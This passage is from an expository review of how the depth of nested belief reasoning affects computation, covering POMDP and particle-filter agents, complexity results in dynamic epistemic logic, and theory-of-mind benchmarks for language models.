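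With a mixture of levels, the exact best response would again require a POMDP, because the agent can't observe which level it faces. Zhu and colleagues use a standard approximation called QMDP, which assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after the next action, so the agent assigns no value to gathering information. In one case study from *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System* (2025), an agent had to get past others whose goals it did not know. A POMDP planner needed five steps, a QMDP planner six and an MDP planner seven. The differences are small, but they come from a single layout in which a wrong guess added only a step or two.

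### Sampling what others might believe

Particle filtering still assumes that the agent sees only part of its situation, but it replaces the full set of probabilities with a sample of guesses, called particles. After each turn, the program predicts each particle's next state, weights the particle by how probable it makes the new observation, and draws a new sample in proportion to the weights. Likely possibilities end up with many particles and unlikely ones with few or none.

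In Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz's interactive particle filter, each particle contains a state of the world and a belief for the other agent. For example, a particle might contain a tiger on the left and a belief for Bob that left and right are equally likely. The program solves Bob's decision problem, finds that he listens, and splits the particle in two, one for each growl he might have heard. It then weights both particles and resamples, which keeps the number of particles from growing over time. At level 2, Bob's belief is itself a set of particles, so the program runs a complete filter inside each outer particle.

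The table compares the time one belief update takes in the tiger game with the time taken by a method that checks every point on a regular grid. The computers were slow by current standards, so the ratios matter more than the times.

| Level | Particles or grid points | Particle filter (seconds) | Grid (seconds) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0.15 | 21.7 | 146 times |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.33 | 85.2 | 257 times |
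| 2 | 500 | 143 | 2,080 | 15 times |
| 2 | 1,000 | 701 | 4,623 | 7 times |

Sampling made level 2 feasible, but it was still much slower than level 1. It took almost 1,000 times as long with 500 particles and more than 2,000 times as long with 1,000. The number of particles still grows exponentially with depth because every particle at one level contains a full set for the next. Level 2 also needed considerably more particles to reach the same accuracy.

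Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz could bound the error only at level 1. At deeper levels, a small error in the belief one agent attributes to another can change the predicted action. On the last turn of the tiger game, Bob should listen if he thinks a door has an 89% chance of being safe, but open it if he thinks the chance is 91%.

The filter doesn't stop the number of future situations from growing either. To slow this growth, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz also sampled the observations that the agent might receive. At level 1, this cut the time to plan four steps ahead in the tiger game from 19 minutes to just under 3. The program could also plan seven steps ahead, whereas without sampling it ran out of memory at five. In a larger problem, in which a drone searched for a moving target, sampling saved little when planning two or three steps ahead because there were only three possible observations.

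### Learning which beliefs to consider

A particle filter wastes computation if most of its guesses are poor. Jha, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning*, train a neural network to propose good ones. "Amortized" means the program does much of the work once, in training, and reuses the result many times. The network suggests a few likely explanations, and the program checks each one by explicit nested reasoning.

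In the first test, one agent tries to put two of ten blocks next to each other, while a second agent either helps or hinders. The program watches and has to infer which, so it must work out what the second agent thinks the first one wants. The 45 possible pairs of blocks and two possible intentions give 90 hypotheses. Using only 6 of them, the program was about as accurate as one that checked all 90. The second test involved cars at a crossroads with blocked views, where a driver might honk after inferring that another driver had not seen a car. In that test, 9 of 72 hypotheses were enough.

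The network alone picked the right pair of blocks only about 17% of the time, but it narrowed the search, and the explicit reasoning corrected its mistakes. A network trained to predict the answer directly, without nested reasoning, did much worse and never correctly predicted that a driver would honk.

The roughly 15-fold and 8-fold savings don't include training. For the block game, Jha and colleagues generated the training examples with exact inference, so the full computation still has to be run at least once. The tests measured how well an observer understood others, not how well an agent planned its own actions, and they went no deeper than level 2.

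*AutoToM* (2025) automates the choice of model. It uses language models to build a model of the agents in a story, and can add nested beliefs when a question requires higher-order reasoning. It answered 75.5% of the questions correctly on a test about people's beliefs and goals, compared with 44.0% for GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. Those questions don't involve nested beliefs, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method handles them.

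### Moving the nesting into training

Some recent planners, such as Pitliya and colleagues' first-order agent, still reason explicitly about the other agent during play. Each further step they plan ahead multiplies the possibilities they must consider for both agents.

Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), in *NestRL*, avoid this by building the levels into training. They write several fixed level-0 policies for a version of Overcooked in which two cooks must settle on one of three recipes without talking. They then train level-1 agents to work with those fixed partners, freeze them, and train a level-2 agent to work with the frozen level-1 agents. The level-2 agent uses a neural network to summarise the game so far instead of computing nested beliefs, so each extra level adds a round of training but needn't slow the agent down during play.

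Level-1 agents learned to wait and see which recipe their partner chose, committing second in 85.5% of games with a level-0 partner. Two agents that both wait can get stuck. The level-2 agent instead learned to commit first, which it did in 79.6% of games with level-1 partners. When partners differed in which recipes they could make, the level-2 agent learned to pick up one ingredient and watch how its partner reacted.

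Biswas and colleagues tried the schedule with six network designs. Compared with training with level-0 partners alone, it raised every design's success rate by 19 to 57 percentage points when the agents played with adaptive partners they had not met in training. The success rate of the team's own design rose from 63% to 82%. In a study with 25 people, their agent completed 79.6% of its dishes, compared with 52.0% for a leading alternative trained only with level-0 partners.

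These results are the best evidence here that a second level can be both worth having and computationally feasible. They don't show that the agent represents what its partner believes about it, since it could do well with partners who wait by following a simple rule, "commit first". Training also fixes the range of partners the agent is ready for, much as a designer's list of candidate models does in an explicit planner. Biswas and colleagues have not yet trained a third level, so nobody knows whether it would improve play enough to justify the extra training.

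## The cost of depth in logical reasoning about knowledge

Logical models of knowledge represent what Bob knows about where a key is by listing the situations he can't rule out, without assigning probabilities. This makes it easier to separate the computation needed for nesting beliefs from other computation, but two lines of research seem to disagree about the effect of depth. In one, limiting the depth of a question about someone's beliefs does not make it tractable, while in the other, each extra level adds another exponential to the time planning can take.

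### Possible worlds

*Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, Burigana and Montali, 2024) introduces its planning method with a puzzle. Ann and Bob each receive a card with a number from 0 to 5. They know the two numbers are consecutive, but each sees only their own. Ann has 3 and Bob has 4.

Ann thinks Bob has 2 or 4, and Bob thinks Ann has 3 or 5. A possible-worlds model has one "world" for each combination of numbers that matters, and a link between two worlds if one of the agents can't tell them apart. With Ann's number first, the worlds form a chain:

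(5, 4) – Bob – (3, 4) – Ann – (3, 2) – Bob – (1, 2) – Ann – (1, 0)

An agent knows a statement if it is true in the actual world and in every world the agent can't tell apart from the actual one. Ann doesn't know Bob's number because it is 4 in the actual world but 2 in (3, 2), which she can't rule out. Each further "knows that" in a statement takes another step along the chain. For example, Bob doesn't know whether Ann knows his number, because he can't rule out (5, 4), where she would know that he has 4 because no card has a 6 on it.

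Ann and Bob both know that (1, 0) is not the actual world, but the model must still include it to evaluate statements of depth 3. Ann thinks Bob may have 2. If he had 2, he would think she might have 1, and if she had 1, she would think he might have 0.

Models of belief replace the links between possible worlds with arrows. All of an agent's arrows from the actual world may lead to other worlds, so the agent can have false beliefs.

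### How events change the model

A public announcement removes worlds. Telling both players "Ann doesn't know Bob's number" removes (5, 4), so Bob learns that Ann has 3. Telling them "Bob doesn't know Ann's number" removes (1, 0), the only world in which he would know it. Both players already knew that Bob was unsure, so this announcement only affects statements of depth 3 and above.

When agents see an event differently, the logic uses an event model, which lists the events that may have happened, what must be true for each to happen, and which of them each agent can tell apart. The update pairs every world with every event that could happen in it.

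In the Sally-Anne test, a false-belief task, Anne moves Sally's marble from a basket to a box while Sally is away. The event model has two events, one in which Anne moves the marble and one in which it stays put. Anne knows which happened, but Sally believes the marble stayed put. After the update, the marble is in the box in the actual world, but Sally's only arrow from that world leads to one where it is in the basket.

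Pairing worlds with events can make the model grow quickly, but doesn't always. *Parameterized Complexity of Dynamic Belief Updates* (Bolander and Lequen, 2022) works through the coordinated attack problem. The model starts with two worlds, one in which General A has decided to attack and one in which he hasn't. If each message could either arrive or fail to arrive in every world, ten messages would produce 2,048 worlds. But a message can arrive only in the world where A decided to attack and all earlier messages arrived, so each message adds one world. After ten deliveries the model has 12 worlds, although the generals now share knowledge to depth 10.

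### Checking what someone believes

*Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik, 2018) expands the 2016 paper that supplied the definition of modal depth used here. Its aim was to resolve a puzzle in cognitive science: people reason about each other's minds every day, yet many researchers believe the problem is computationally intractable, and some attribute this to the nesting of beliefs.

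In their version of the problem, the input is an initial model, a series of event models and a statement, and the task is to decide whether the statement is true after the last event. Ordinary false-belief tasks have this form. The problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is PSPACE-hard and a computer can solve it with a polynomial amount of memory. Aucher and Schwarzentruber (2013), in *On the Complexity of Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, had already proved this for a broader class of models. They also note that checking takes only polynomial time when every event is a public announcement. This makes sense because announcements can only shrink the model.

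Even with a single agent and a statement limited to depth 1, the problem is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. Suppose Ann leaves an office with 30 lights, each of which may or may not come on while she is away. She then considers 2<sup>30</sup>, or about a billion, combinations possible. Does she consider it possible that the lights satisfy a long list of conditions, such as "light 1 or light 4 is on, or light 9 is off"? This question only concerns what Ann knows about the lights, but answering it could mean searching through a vast number of combinations.

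Keeping both the number of updates and the number of events per update small makes the problem tractable. If there are *u* updates with at most *e* events each, the final model is at most *e*<sup>*u*</sup> times as large as the initial one. This limit is 32 times for five updates with two events each, and about a million times for ten updates with four events each. Once the computer has built the final model, it can check a statement of any depth in time that grows polynomially with the size of the model and the statement.

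Van de Pol and colleagues point out that an existing formalisation of false-belief tasks never needed more than four events in one action, but that limit may only reflect the simplicity of laboratory tasks. Whether everyday situations also involve few updates and few possible events is an empirical question.

The difficulty may come from reasoning about change in general, rather than from anything special about other minds. Reasoning about facts alone can be just as hard. *The Complexity of Limited Belief Reasoning* (Chen, Saffidine and Schwering, 2018) instead uses "depth" to mean the number of times a single agent splits a problem into cases. The paper finds that the agent's reasoning is tractable if that number is constant and PSPACE-complete if it is part of the input.

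Several studies found that people's performance in reasoning about nested beliefs drops sharply from the fourth level, although not all research agrees. Van de Pol and colleagues caution that people may struggle for reasons unrelated to computational complexity, such as limited working memory.

Nesting may still make the problem harder for computers, even though the problem is already hard without it. The proof of PSPACE-hardness uses nested beliefs to express statements of the form "for every *x* there is a *y* such that…", with one more level of nesting for each variable. For a single agent, who has no other minds to reason about, the researchers could prove only NP-hardness.

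### The depth a question needs

A question's modal depth can be much lower than the depth of reasoning needed to answer it. Suppose Ann again has 3 but Bob has 2. Someone announces that Bob doesn't know Ann's number, and then that Ann doesn't know Bob's. Does Bob now know Ann's number?

The question has depth 1, and the answer is yes. Bob knows that Ann has 1 or 3. If she had 1, she would at first have thought he had 0 or 2. The first announcement would have ruled out 0, because with 0 he would have known her number. She would then have known he had 2, and the second announcement would have been false. So she has 3. To work this out, Bob has to consider what Ann would have concluded about what he knew.

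Bolander and Lequen prove that the depth needed is never more than

depth of the question + number of updates × greatest depth of any event's precondition

A precondition is a statement that must be true for the event to happen. In the example, both preconditions have depth 1, so the limit is 1 + 2 × 1 = 3. Bob needed this depth because he had to know what Ann would know about what he knew.

If a program never has to reason beyond a certain depth, it can simplify the model after each update by discarding distinctions that matter only at greater depths. If the numbers of agents and facts are also fixed, the simplified model can't grow beyond a fixed size, however many events each update contains, so checking is tractable. Bolander and Lequen see this as "some evidence" that the depth of reasoning required is the real source of complexity. Van de Pol and colleagues had limited only the depth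 of the question.

The evidence is limited, though, because great depth doesn't always require a large model. Ten messages between the generals produce knowledge of depth 10 in a model with 12 worlds. Limiting the depth doesn't help with Ann's lights, where the number of facts causes the difficulty. A small model makes checking quick, and a model stays small if there are few updates with few events each, or if there are few agents, few facts and shallow reasoning.

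Bolander and Lequen reached their result while completing a classification that van de Pol and colleagues had begun. The classification covers seven quantities: the number of agents, the number of facts, the number of updates, the number of events per update, the length of the preconditions, and the length and depth of the question. For each of the 128 ways of choosing which of these to keep small, it records whether checking is tractable. Bolander and Lequen classified 12 of the 14 combinations that were still open as intractable and the other two as tractable.

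One of the 12 appears to be wrong. The map lists checking as intractable when the question can be long and each update can contain many events, even if the question's depth and everything else are small. But the paper's own method should work there too, because a computer can check even a long statement quickly in a small model. Bolander and colleagues later stated the condition using the question's depth and left out its length. The journal published a correction to the paper in 2025, which is worth consulting before relying on a particular entry.

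### Finding a plan

In epistemic planning, a program has to find a series of actions that produces the desired facts and knowledge, rather than being given the events as in the checking problem. For example, the goal might be that Bob knows where the key is and Ann knows that he does.

Without restrictions, this problem is undecidable. One of Bolander and Lequen's proofs helps explain why. It uses a chain of worlds, much like the one for the generals, as the memory of a simulated computer. Each world stores one symbol, and each update carries out one step of a program. If a plan can contain any number of actions, deciding whether one exists can require deciding whether a program ever reaches a certain state, which no general procedure can do.

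Bolander and colleagues avoid this by capping the depth of the planner's reasoning at a number *b*. After each action, the planner replaces its model with the smallest one that agrees with it on every statement up to depth *b*.

It does this with a method from *Better Bounded Bisimulation Contractions* (Bolander and Burigana, 2024). A world *d* steps from the actual one only has to match the original to depth *b* − *d*, because reaching it has already used *d* levels. In the first card puzzle, with Ann holding 3 and Bob 4, a planner with *b* = 2 can discard (1, 0), which is three steps away. It needs the numbers the players hold in (1, 2), but not what they would know there. The standard method compares all worlds to the full depth and can leave an exponentially larger model.

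The planner can use theory of mind about the other agents up to order *b*, while the agents in its model can use it only up to order *b* − 1. Bolander and Burigana explain that agents limited to depth 2 can reason about what others know, but not about what others know about them.

### Counting the situations

With a cap on depth, the planner can distinguish only a finite number of situations, so its search has to end. That number grows extremely fast with each added level of depth.

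Suppose there are two agents, Ann and Bob, and one fact, whether the key is in the drawer. At depth 0, the planner can distinguish 2 situations. At depth 1, each situation also includes which of those two each agent considers possible. An agent may consider only the first possible, only the second, both or neither, so there are 4 options per agent and 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 situations in total.

At depth 2, Ann and Bob may each consider any selection of those 32 situations possible. There are 2<sup>32</sup> selections for each agent, so the total number of situations is 2 × 2<sup>32</sup> × 2<sup>32</sup> = 2<sup>65</sup>, or about 37 billion billion. At depth 3, the number of situations has about 22 billion billion digits.

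For *p* facts and *a* agents, the number of situations *N<sub>h</sub>* at depth *h* is

*N*<sub>0</sub> = 2<sup>*p*</sup>

*N<sub>h</sub>* = 2<sup>*p* + *a* × *N*<sub>*h*−1</sub></sup>

At each level, the number of situations from the level below appears in an exponent. The total therefore grows much faster than the *M*<sup>*l*</sup> estimate for interactive POMDPs, which assumes a fixed list of *M* candidate models. In the logical setting, an agent may consider any set of lower-level situations possible, and each additional situation doubles the number of such sets.

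The count includes odd cases in which an agent considers nothing possible. Excluding them leaves 18 situations at depth 1 and about 137 billion at depth 2, and the total at each depth still grows exponentially with the total at the depth before.

Bolander and colleagues prove that a version of their planner that never explores the same situation twice runs in (*b* + 1)-fold exponential time, where *b* is the depth of reasoning. If *x* grows in proportion to the number of agents and facts, the main factor in the running time is 2<sup>*x*</sup> at depth 0, 2 to the power 2<sup>*x*</sup> at depth 1, and so on.

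### Why both results can hold

Checking follows one given history, while planning may have to search every situation that the actions can produce. With ten possible actions and a series of ten steps, checking takes only ten updates, but a planner may have to consider 10<sup>10</sup> series, and even more if longer plans are allowed. Many of these series may lead to situations that the planner can't tell apart, and it needs to explore only one from each such group. The more levels it uses, the more situations it can tell apart, so depth determines how large the search can become.

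This is why van de Pol and colleagues found no evidence that the depth of a question makes checking intractable, while Bolander and colleagues found that every level of planning adds an exponential to the complexity. An observer may be able to quickly answer a deeply nested question about what Ann and Bob know, yet be unable to plan how to bring about that state of knowledge.

Planning is also fixed-parameter tractable if the reasoning depth, the number of agents and the number of facts are all fixed. Bolander and colleagues suggest that this may be realistic for many practical applications. But the guarantee is weaker than it seems, because the bound on the number of situations can be enormous. With only two agents and one fact, it is already 2<sup>65</sup> at depth 2. This is a worst case, though, and a planner can usually reach only a small fraction of those situations from its starting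 point.

### Using only as much depth as the task needs

The planner starts with the depth of the goal and adds a level whenever it fails to find a plan, so the right depth doesn't have to be set in advance. Any plan it returns is correct, and if a plan exists, it will eventually find one. When no action depends on what anyone knows, the depth of the goal is enough.

To show how much this can save, Bolander and colleagues designed a task called Switches. An agent has to turn on several switches, each supervised by a different colleague. Only the agent and that colleague see the switch go on, and everyone else believes nothing has changed. The agents can also tell each other which switches are on.

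The goal is only that all the switches are on, so it has depth 0. The depth-bounded planner therefore ignores what the colleagues believe, leaves out the communication actions, and represents each situation with a single world. The standard planner used for comparison tracks every colleague's beliefs, and its model gets deeper with each switch.

| Switches | Depth-bounded planner | Standard planner |
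|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 seconds | 5 minutes |
| 9 | 3 minutes | No plan after 30 minutes |

The researchers chose this task to favour their method, since it includes many false beliefs that are irrelevant to the goal. The depth-bounded planner was also consistently faster on several established test problems. The two planners usually explored a similar number of situations on those problems, so the speed advantage seems to come mainly from its smaller models.

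Even at depth 0, one more switch made the planner take about 11 times as long. This is probably because the version Bolander and colleagues tested doesn't check whether it has already reached a situation. There are 362,880 orders in which to turn on nine switches, nine times as many as for eight, but only 512 combinations of on and off. The version that does check should therefore do much better, but they had not yet implemented it.

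A planner can miss plans if the designer fixes the depth instead of letting the planner raise it. Suppose Ann has 3, Bob has 4, and the goal is for Bob to know Ann's number. The single announcement "Ann doesn't know Bob's number" is enough. The goal has depth 1, but Bob has to reason about what Ann would know if she had 5, so a planner capped at depth 1 can't confirm that the announcement works. It might find a longer plan, such as having Ann walk over and show Bob her card, but if no such action is available, it will find no plan.

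A planner that keeps adding levels would find the announcement at depth 2. But if no plan exists at any depth, it may never stop.

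## Depth and its cost in language-model agents

Bolander and colleagues' planner works to an explicit depth, which it can raise one level at a time. A language model has no such setting, so researchers have to judge how deeply it can reason from its answers to nested questions. They would need a separate test to find out whether it reasons the same way when it faces a partner or an opponent.

### Two early tests

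In 2023, most theory-of-mind tests for language models stopped at second order, but *HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) went up to fourth. In its stories, five characters enter a room and leave one by one, and each may move an object to another container before leaving. In half of the stories, some characters later give others false information about the object. Each story has five multiple-choice questions, from order 0 ("Where is the pear really?") to order 4 ("Where does Emma think Aiden thinks Isabella thinks Benjamin thinks the pear is?"). GPT-4, the best of the four models tested, correctly answered nearly all of the order 0 questions, a little over 20% of the order 4 questions and 59% of all questions.

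GPT-4 gave the same answer to the fourth-order question as to the first-order one 60% of the time, although the correct answers matched only 22% of the time. It often seems to have answered a lower-order question than the one it was asked.

Street, Siy and colleagues (2024) were more optimistic in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*. They wrote seven short stories and asked whether statements about the characters' thoughts and feelings were true or false. They count the respondent's own mental state as an order, so their orders 2 to 6 correspond to orders 1 to 5 here.

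| Order | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| 2 | 95% | 95% | 93% |
| 3 | 73% | 79% | 82% |
| 4 | 82% | 77% | 98% |
| 5 | 93% | 71% | 82% |

Street and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 outperformed adults at the highest order, but they found no statistically significant difference there. Each order had only 14 statements, so a single answer changes the score by 7 percentage points. They also scored humans by the majority answer to each statement, which tells us little about how a typical person would do.

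GPT-4 scored a little over 20% on one set of fourth-order questions and 82% on another. Guessing explains some of the gap, since random answers would score about 7% on the first set, which has fifteen options per question, and 50% on the second, which has two. The questions may also differ in how much nesting they require.

### Does the question need the nesting?

One objection to such tests is that a model may recognise a familiar story. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) describes a study in which GPT-4 solved 75% of a set of false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. But He and colleagues cite Tomer Ullman's finding that small changes to such stories reversed GPT-3.5's answers. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), many of these errors disappear when the story spells out what the changes imply about the physical situation,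 so not all of them are failures to reason about minds.

New stories are less likely to match a model's training data. Street and colleagues wrote theirs by hand and kept them out of the published paper. Yinghui He and colleagues generated theirs at random, added irrelevant sentences, and spread the correct answers across the beginning, middle and end of the stories.

Deeper questions may also be harder simply because they come with more text. He and colleagues kept story length constant by asking all five questions about the same story. Street and colleagues matched their statements about mental states with factual statements containing the same number of clauses. GPT-4 got 94% of the factual statements and 89% of the mental-state statements right, a significant difference, so sentence length does not fully explain the difficulty.

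The most damaging objection is that many nested questions have answers that need no nesting. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures this with "effective order". The question "Where does Ann think Bob thinks the key is?" involves two beliefs, where Ann thinks the key is and where she thinks Bob thinks it is. The effective order is the number of different events that settle these beliefs, taking the latest such event in the story for each. In the office story, Ann's own belief comes from moving the key to the drawer, and her belief about Bob's comes from when they both saw it on the table, so the effective order is 2. If Bob had been sitting beside her when she moved the key, that one event would have settled both beliefs, and the same question would have had an effective order of 1.

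By this measure, the fourth-order questions in He and colleagues' test have an average effective order of 2.07, and only 3 of the 120 have an effective order of 4. For 85% of the 120, the correct answer is also the object's real location or the answer to a lower-order version of the question. Street and colleagues' highest-order statements average only 2.00, but this estimate is less certain because You and colleagues used a language model to identify the events in those stories.

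The older test also has conflicting answer keys. It includes every question twice, with different instructions, and You et al. found that the two official answers differ for 55 of the 120 fourth-order questions. A model that gives the same answer both times can therefore score at most 77% at order 4 and 88.5% overall.

To build their own test, HopToM, You and colleagues planned who would see what before writing the stories, so that every level of a question depends on a different event. Models have to produce an answer instead of choosing one. Each story has control questions that are nested just as deeply but can be answered with a shortcut. In a pilot study, 20 people who could not reread the stories got 42% of the fourth-order controls right but only 7% of the full fourth-order questions. A test that allows shortcuts can therefore make respondents seem to reason more deeply than they do.

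### Accuracy by order in 2026

You et al. tested four models in September 2026. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to questions that need every level. The first five columns of scores are for models that answered directly. The last two are averages for the same models. The first of these is for step-by-step reasoning in the answer and covers only the stories written as prose. The second is for extended thinking before answering.

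| Order | GPT-6 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Average | Average, step by step | Average, extended thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.0 | 69.5 | 72.5 | 60.0 | 73.5 | 90.3 | – |
| 2 | 62.0 | 33.0 | 34.5 | 49.0 | 44.6 | 62.0 | – |
| 3 | 58.5 | 42.5 | 41.0 | 32.5 | 43.6 | 49.8 | – |
| 4 | 32.5 | 16.0 | 17.0 | 14.5 | 20.0 | 39.3 | 60.5 |
| 5 | 36.0 | 21.5 | 16.0 | 14.0 | 21.9 | 34.8 | 57.9 |

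Accuracy falls steeply with order when models answer directly, but extended thinking roughly triples it at the fourth order. The fifth order looks no harder than the fourth, probably because of how the stories are built. The deepest level always depends on one of the earliest events, so a model that names an early location will sometimes be right.

The answer format also affects accuracy, and the effect differs between models. When given seven options, Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 35% to 89% on the full-order questions in prose, while GPT-6 Sol stayed at about 55% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell by one point. You et al. suggest that options provide cues and let a model eliminate wrong answers. Elimination alone seems unlikely to explain a 54-point gain, because the wrong options can include the object's real location and the answers to shallower questions. Claude's low score without options therefore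 probably understates its ability to track nested beliefs.

### What longer reasoning costs

In research on slightly older models, more reasoning lowered scores. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results on He and colleagues' test for nine models, most of them from 2025. OpenAI's o3 scored 99.6% at order 0, then 91.2%, 73.3%, 62.5% and 46.7% at orders 1 to 4. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, scored 19.6% at order 4, compared with 60.8% for DeepSeek-V3, which does not. Raising o3's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest reduced its overall score from 83.8% to 69.3%.

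Gong and colleagues conclude that long deliberation is a liability in complex theory-of-mind tasks, but part of the effect may come from their limit on response length. Where they could, they limited each response to 2,048 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. That is roughly 8,000 characters, and DeepSeek-R1's errors cluster between 8,000 and 10,000, so some of those responses may have hit the limit before reaching an answer. This would also explain why stopping Qwen3-8B after 1,500 tokens of thinking and making it answer raised its score from 48.1% to 70.6%.

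The conflicting answer keys add to the doubt. The researchers' counts show they used both copies of the questions, which capped the possible score at 88.5%, and o3 already scored 83.8% at the lowest effort. With newer models and cleaner questions, You et al. found a large benefit from extended thinking.

You and colleagues also compared ways of organising the reasoning. TimeToM tracks each character's beliefs over time, and RecToM prompts the model to reason recursively. Both call the model repeatedly. In the researchers' own method, HopTrace, the model reads the story once and records which characters saw each event and who knew that those characters had seen it. An ordinary program then works out the answers from those records.

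| Method | Model calls per story | Tokens per story | Questions answered per story | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopTrace | 1 | 4,235 | 9 | 76.6% |
| TimeToM | 34.1 | 86,259 | 5 | 55.3% |
| RecToM | 32.4 | 164,641 | 5 | 54.9% |

The accuracy figures cover the five full-order questions per story. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning scored 55.2%, so the two methods with many calls gained nothing on average from their extra computation. The token totals combine all five orders, so they don't show how many tokens each further order adds.

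### Making a model recurse

Several methods use prompts to structure a model's reasoning. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) describes one that has the model first filter a story down to what a character knows, and another, DEL-ToM, that uses extra computation for reasoning based on dynamic epistemic logic. These methods help a model answer questions, but an agent in a game also has to use its predictions to choose a move.

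*K-Level Reasoning* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) implements recursive reasoning in a language model by nesting predictions. At K = 1, the model chooses a move from the rules, the current situation and past play. At K = 2, it first opens a separate session for each opponent and predicts that opponent's move by reasoning in its place at K = 1. It then uses these predictions to choose its own move. At K = 3, each simulated opponent reasons at K = 2, which requires simulating its own opponents in turn. K = 1, 2 and 3 correspond to theory of mind of orders 0, 1 and 2.

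The researchers tested GPT-4 in two games, each with one player and four opponents. The first is the number-picking game, with a target of 0.8 times the average instead of two-thirds. In the second, the players bid each day for water that only one of them can have, and try to survive for ten days.

| Player's order | Rounds won against order 0 | Rounds won against order 1 | Days survived against order 0 | Days survived against order 1 |
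|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 4% | 5.9 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 82% | 52% | 9.4 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 77% | 60% | 9.4 | 8.3 |

The first level brought most of the gain. The model also did better when it simulated its opponents in separate sessions. Across seven kinds of opponent in the number game, the first-order player won 65% of rounds, compared with 40% for a player that predicted its opponents' moves and chose its own within a single prompt.

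Some of the benefit may come from the extra steps making GPT-4 weigh the payoffs more carefully, rather than from nesting. In the prisoner's dilemma, two zero-order players cooperated in all ten trials, while two second-order players betrayed each other in all ten. But in a single round, betrayal earns more whatever the other player does, so a player can choose it without predicting anything.

The first level increased token use from 14,900 to 124,900 per number game and from 22,000 to 91,600 per water game. But using more tokens did not guarantee success. A method in which the model criticised and revised its own choices used 152,400 tokens per number game and won only 37% of rounds.

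### Calls per move

The call counts here are derived from the procedure, not measured, with one call for every move the model predicts or chooses. With two agents, a zero-order Ann makes one call, to choose her move. A first-order Ann makes two, one to predict Bob's move and one to choose hers. A second-order Ann makes three, because she first predicts the move that Bob expects from her, then Bob's response to it, and then chooses. An agent of order *n* therefore needs *n* + 1 calls. With four opponents, as in Zhang and colleagues' games, the same procedure takes 1, 5 and 21 calls for orders zero, one and two.

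An agent that weighs all three orders, like Mu and colleagues' adaptive agent, has to predict what Bob would do at each of them. The three predictions take 1, 2 and 3 calls, and Ann's own choice brings the total to 7. One call is a repeat, because predicting a second-order Bob also starts with predicting what a zero-order Bob would do. If the program stores that answer, it needs only 6 calls.

For an agent that weighs every order from 0 to *n*, the totals are

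without storage: (*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/2 + 1

with storage: 2*n* + 2

At *n* = 5, this takes 22 calls without storage and 12 with it. As with Hoang and Low's tables of actions, reusing stored results is safe only if both agents have the same information.

### Why a second level can make things worse

Mu and colleagues attribute cases in which higher-order agents do worse to a mismatch between partners. They also note two explanations from earlier researchers. One is that language models are not good enough at higher-order reasoning, so their errors can compound. If each call has a 90% chance of being right and the errors are independent, a first-order agent gets every step right 81% of the time and a second-order agent 73%. The other explanation is over-reasoning, in which every step is right but the partner is simpler than the agent assumes.

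Changing the partner helps to separate compounding errors from over-reasoning, because compounding errors should hurt a second-order agent whoever it plays with, while over-reasoning should hurt it only with simple partners. In Zhang and colleagues' number game, the second-order player did 5 percentage points worse than the first-order player against zero-order opponents and 8 points better against first-order opponents. Over-reasoning would produce this pattern, but each percentage comes from only ten games of ten rounds, so both differences could easily be chance.

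The number game also allows a player to reason one level too deep and still win. In the first round, zero-order players chose about 47 on average, the first-order player 38 and the second-order player 33. Against four opponents who all choose 47, the winning target is about 36, so either the first-order or the second-order player would win, though the second-order player's choice is slightly too low.

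Mu and colleagues' A-or-B game is a stricter test. In the last-move version, the second-order agent scored perfectly with first-order partners but always failed with zero-order ones. The perfect scores show that it reasoned correctly, so compounding errors can't explain the failures.

Another way to separate the explanations is to tell the model how deeply its opponent reasons. Zhang and Sarkar did this for target depths of up to ten steps and found that models erred by taking the wrong number of steps, not by miscalculating a best response. With a 5% chance of error at each step, accuracy would average 76% over depths 1 to 10. Three of their four models came close to or exceeded that average, so errors should reduce such models' accuracy only slightly over the two or three steps that a first-order or second-order agent takes.

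When a model answers questions about a story, it has no partner to overestimate and the question sets the depth, so the fall in accuracy with order has to come from errors. Often the model stops at a shallower level than the question requires, as GPT-4 seems to have done in 2023, rather than making small slips that build up from level to level. You et al. examined two models whose internals they could inspect, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. At fourth order, 75% of Gemma's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen's were correct answers to a shallower version of the question. The researchers then hid individual paragraphs of the story from the models. Most of these shallower answers depended on the paragraph that settled the shallower question, and hiding the paragraph that settled the full question made almost no difference.

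HopTrace has a program do the recursion, which separates errors in the recursion from errors in recording who saw what. When the models had to apply HopTrace's rules themselves, accuracy fell by an average of 20 points. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 stayed close to their accuracy with the full method, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash fell to 29% and 34%. The stronger models could therefore carry out the nested steps, and their remaining errors came mostly from the records. On 90 questions for which the researchers supplied correct records, the program's accuracy rose from 73% to 100%.

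A designer can use these differences to choose a remedy. If the agent's reasoning steps are going wrong, a stronger model or a program helps. If the agent is overestimating its partner, it needs a better estimate of how the partner thinks, because more accurate reasoning at the same depth won't help.

### From answering questions to acting

An agent that scores well on a theory-of-mind test may not act on what it infers. *SimpleToM* (2024) reports a gap between inferring a mental state explicitly and applying it implicitly, similar to the one Goel and colleagues found in Overcooked.

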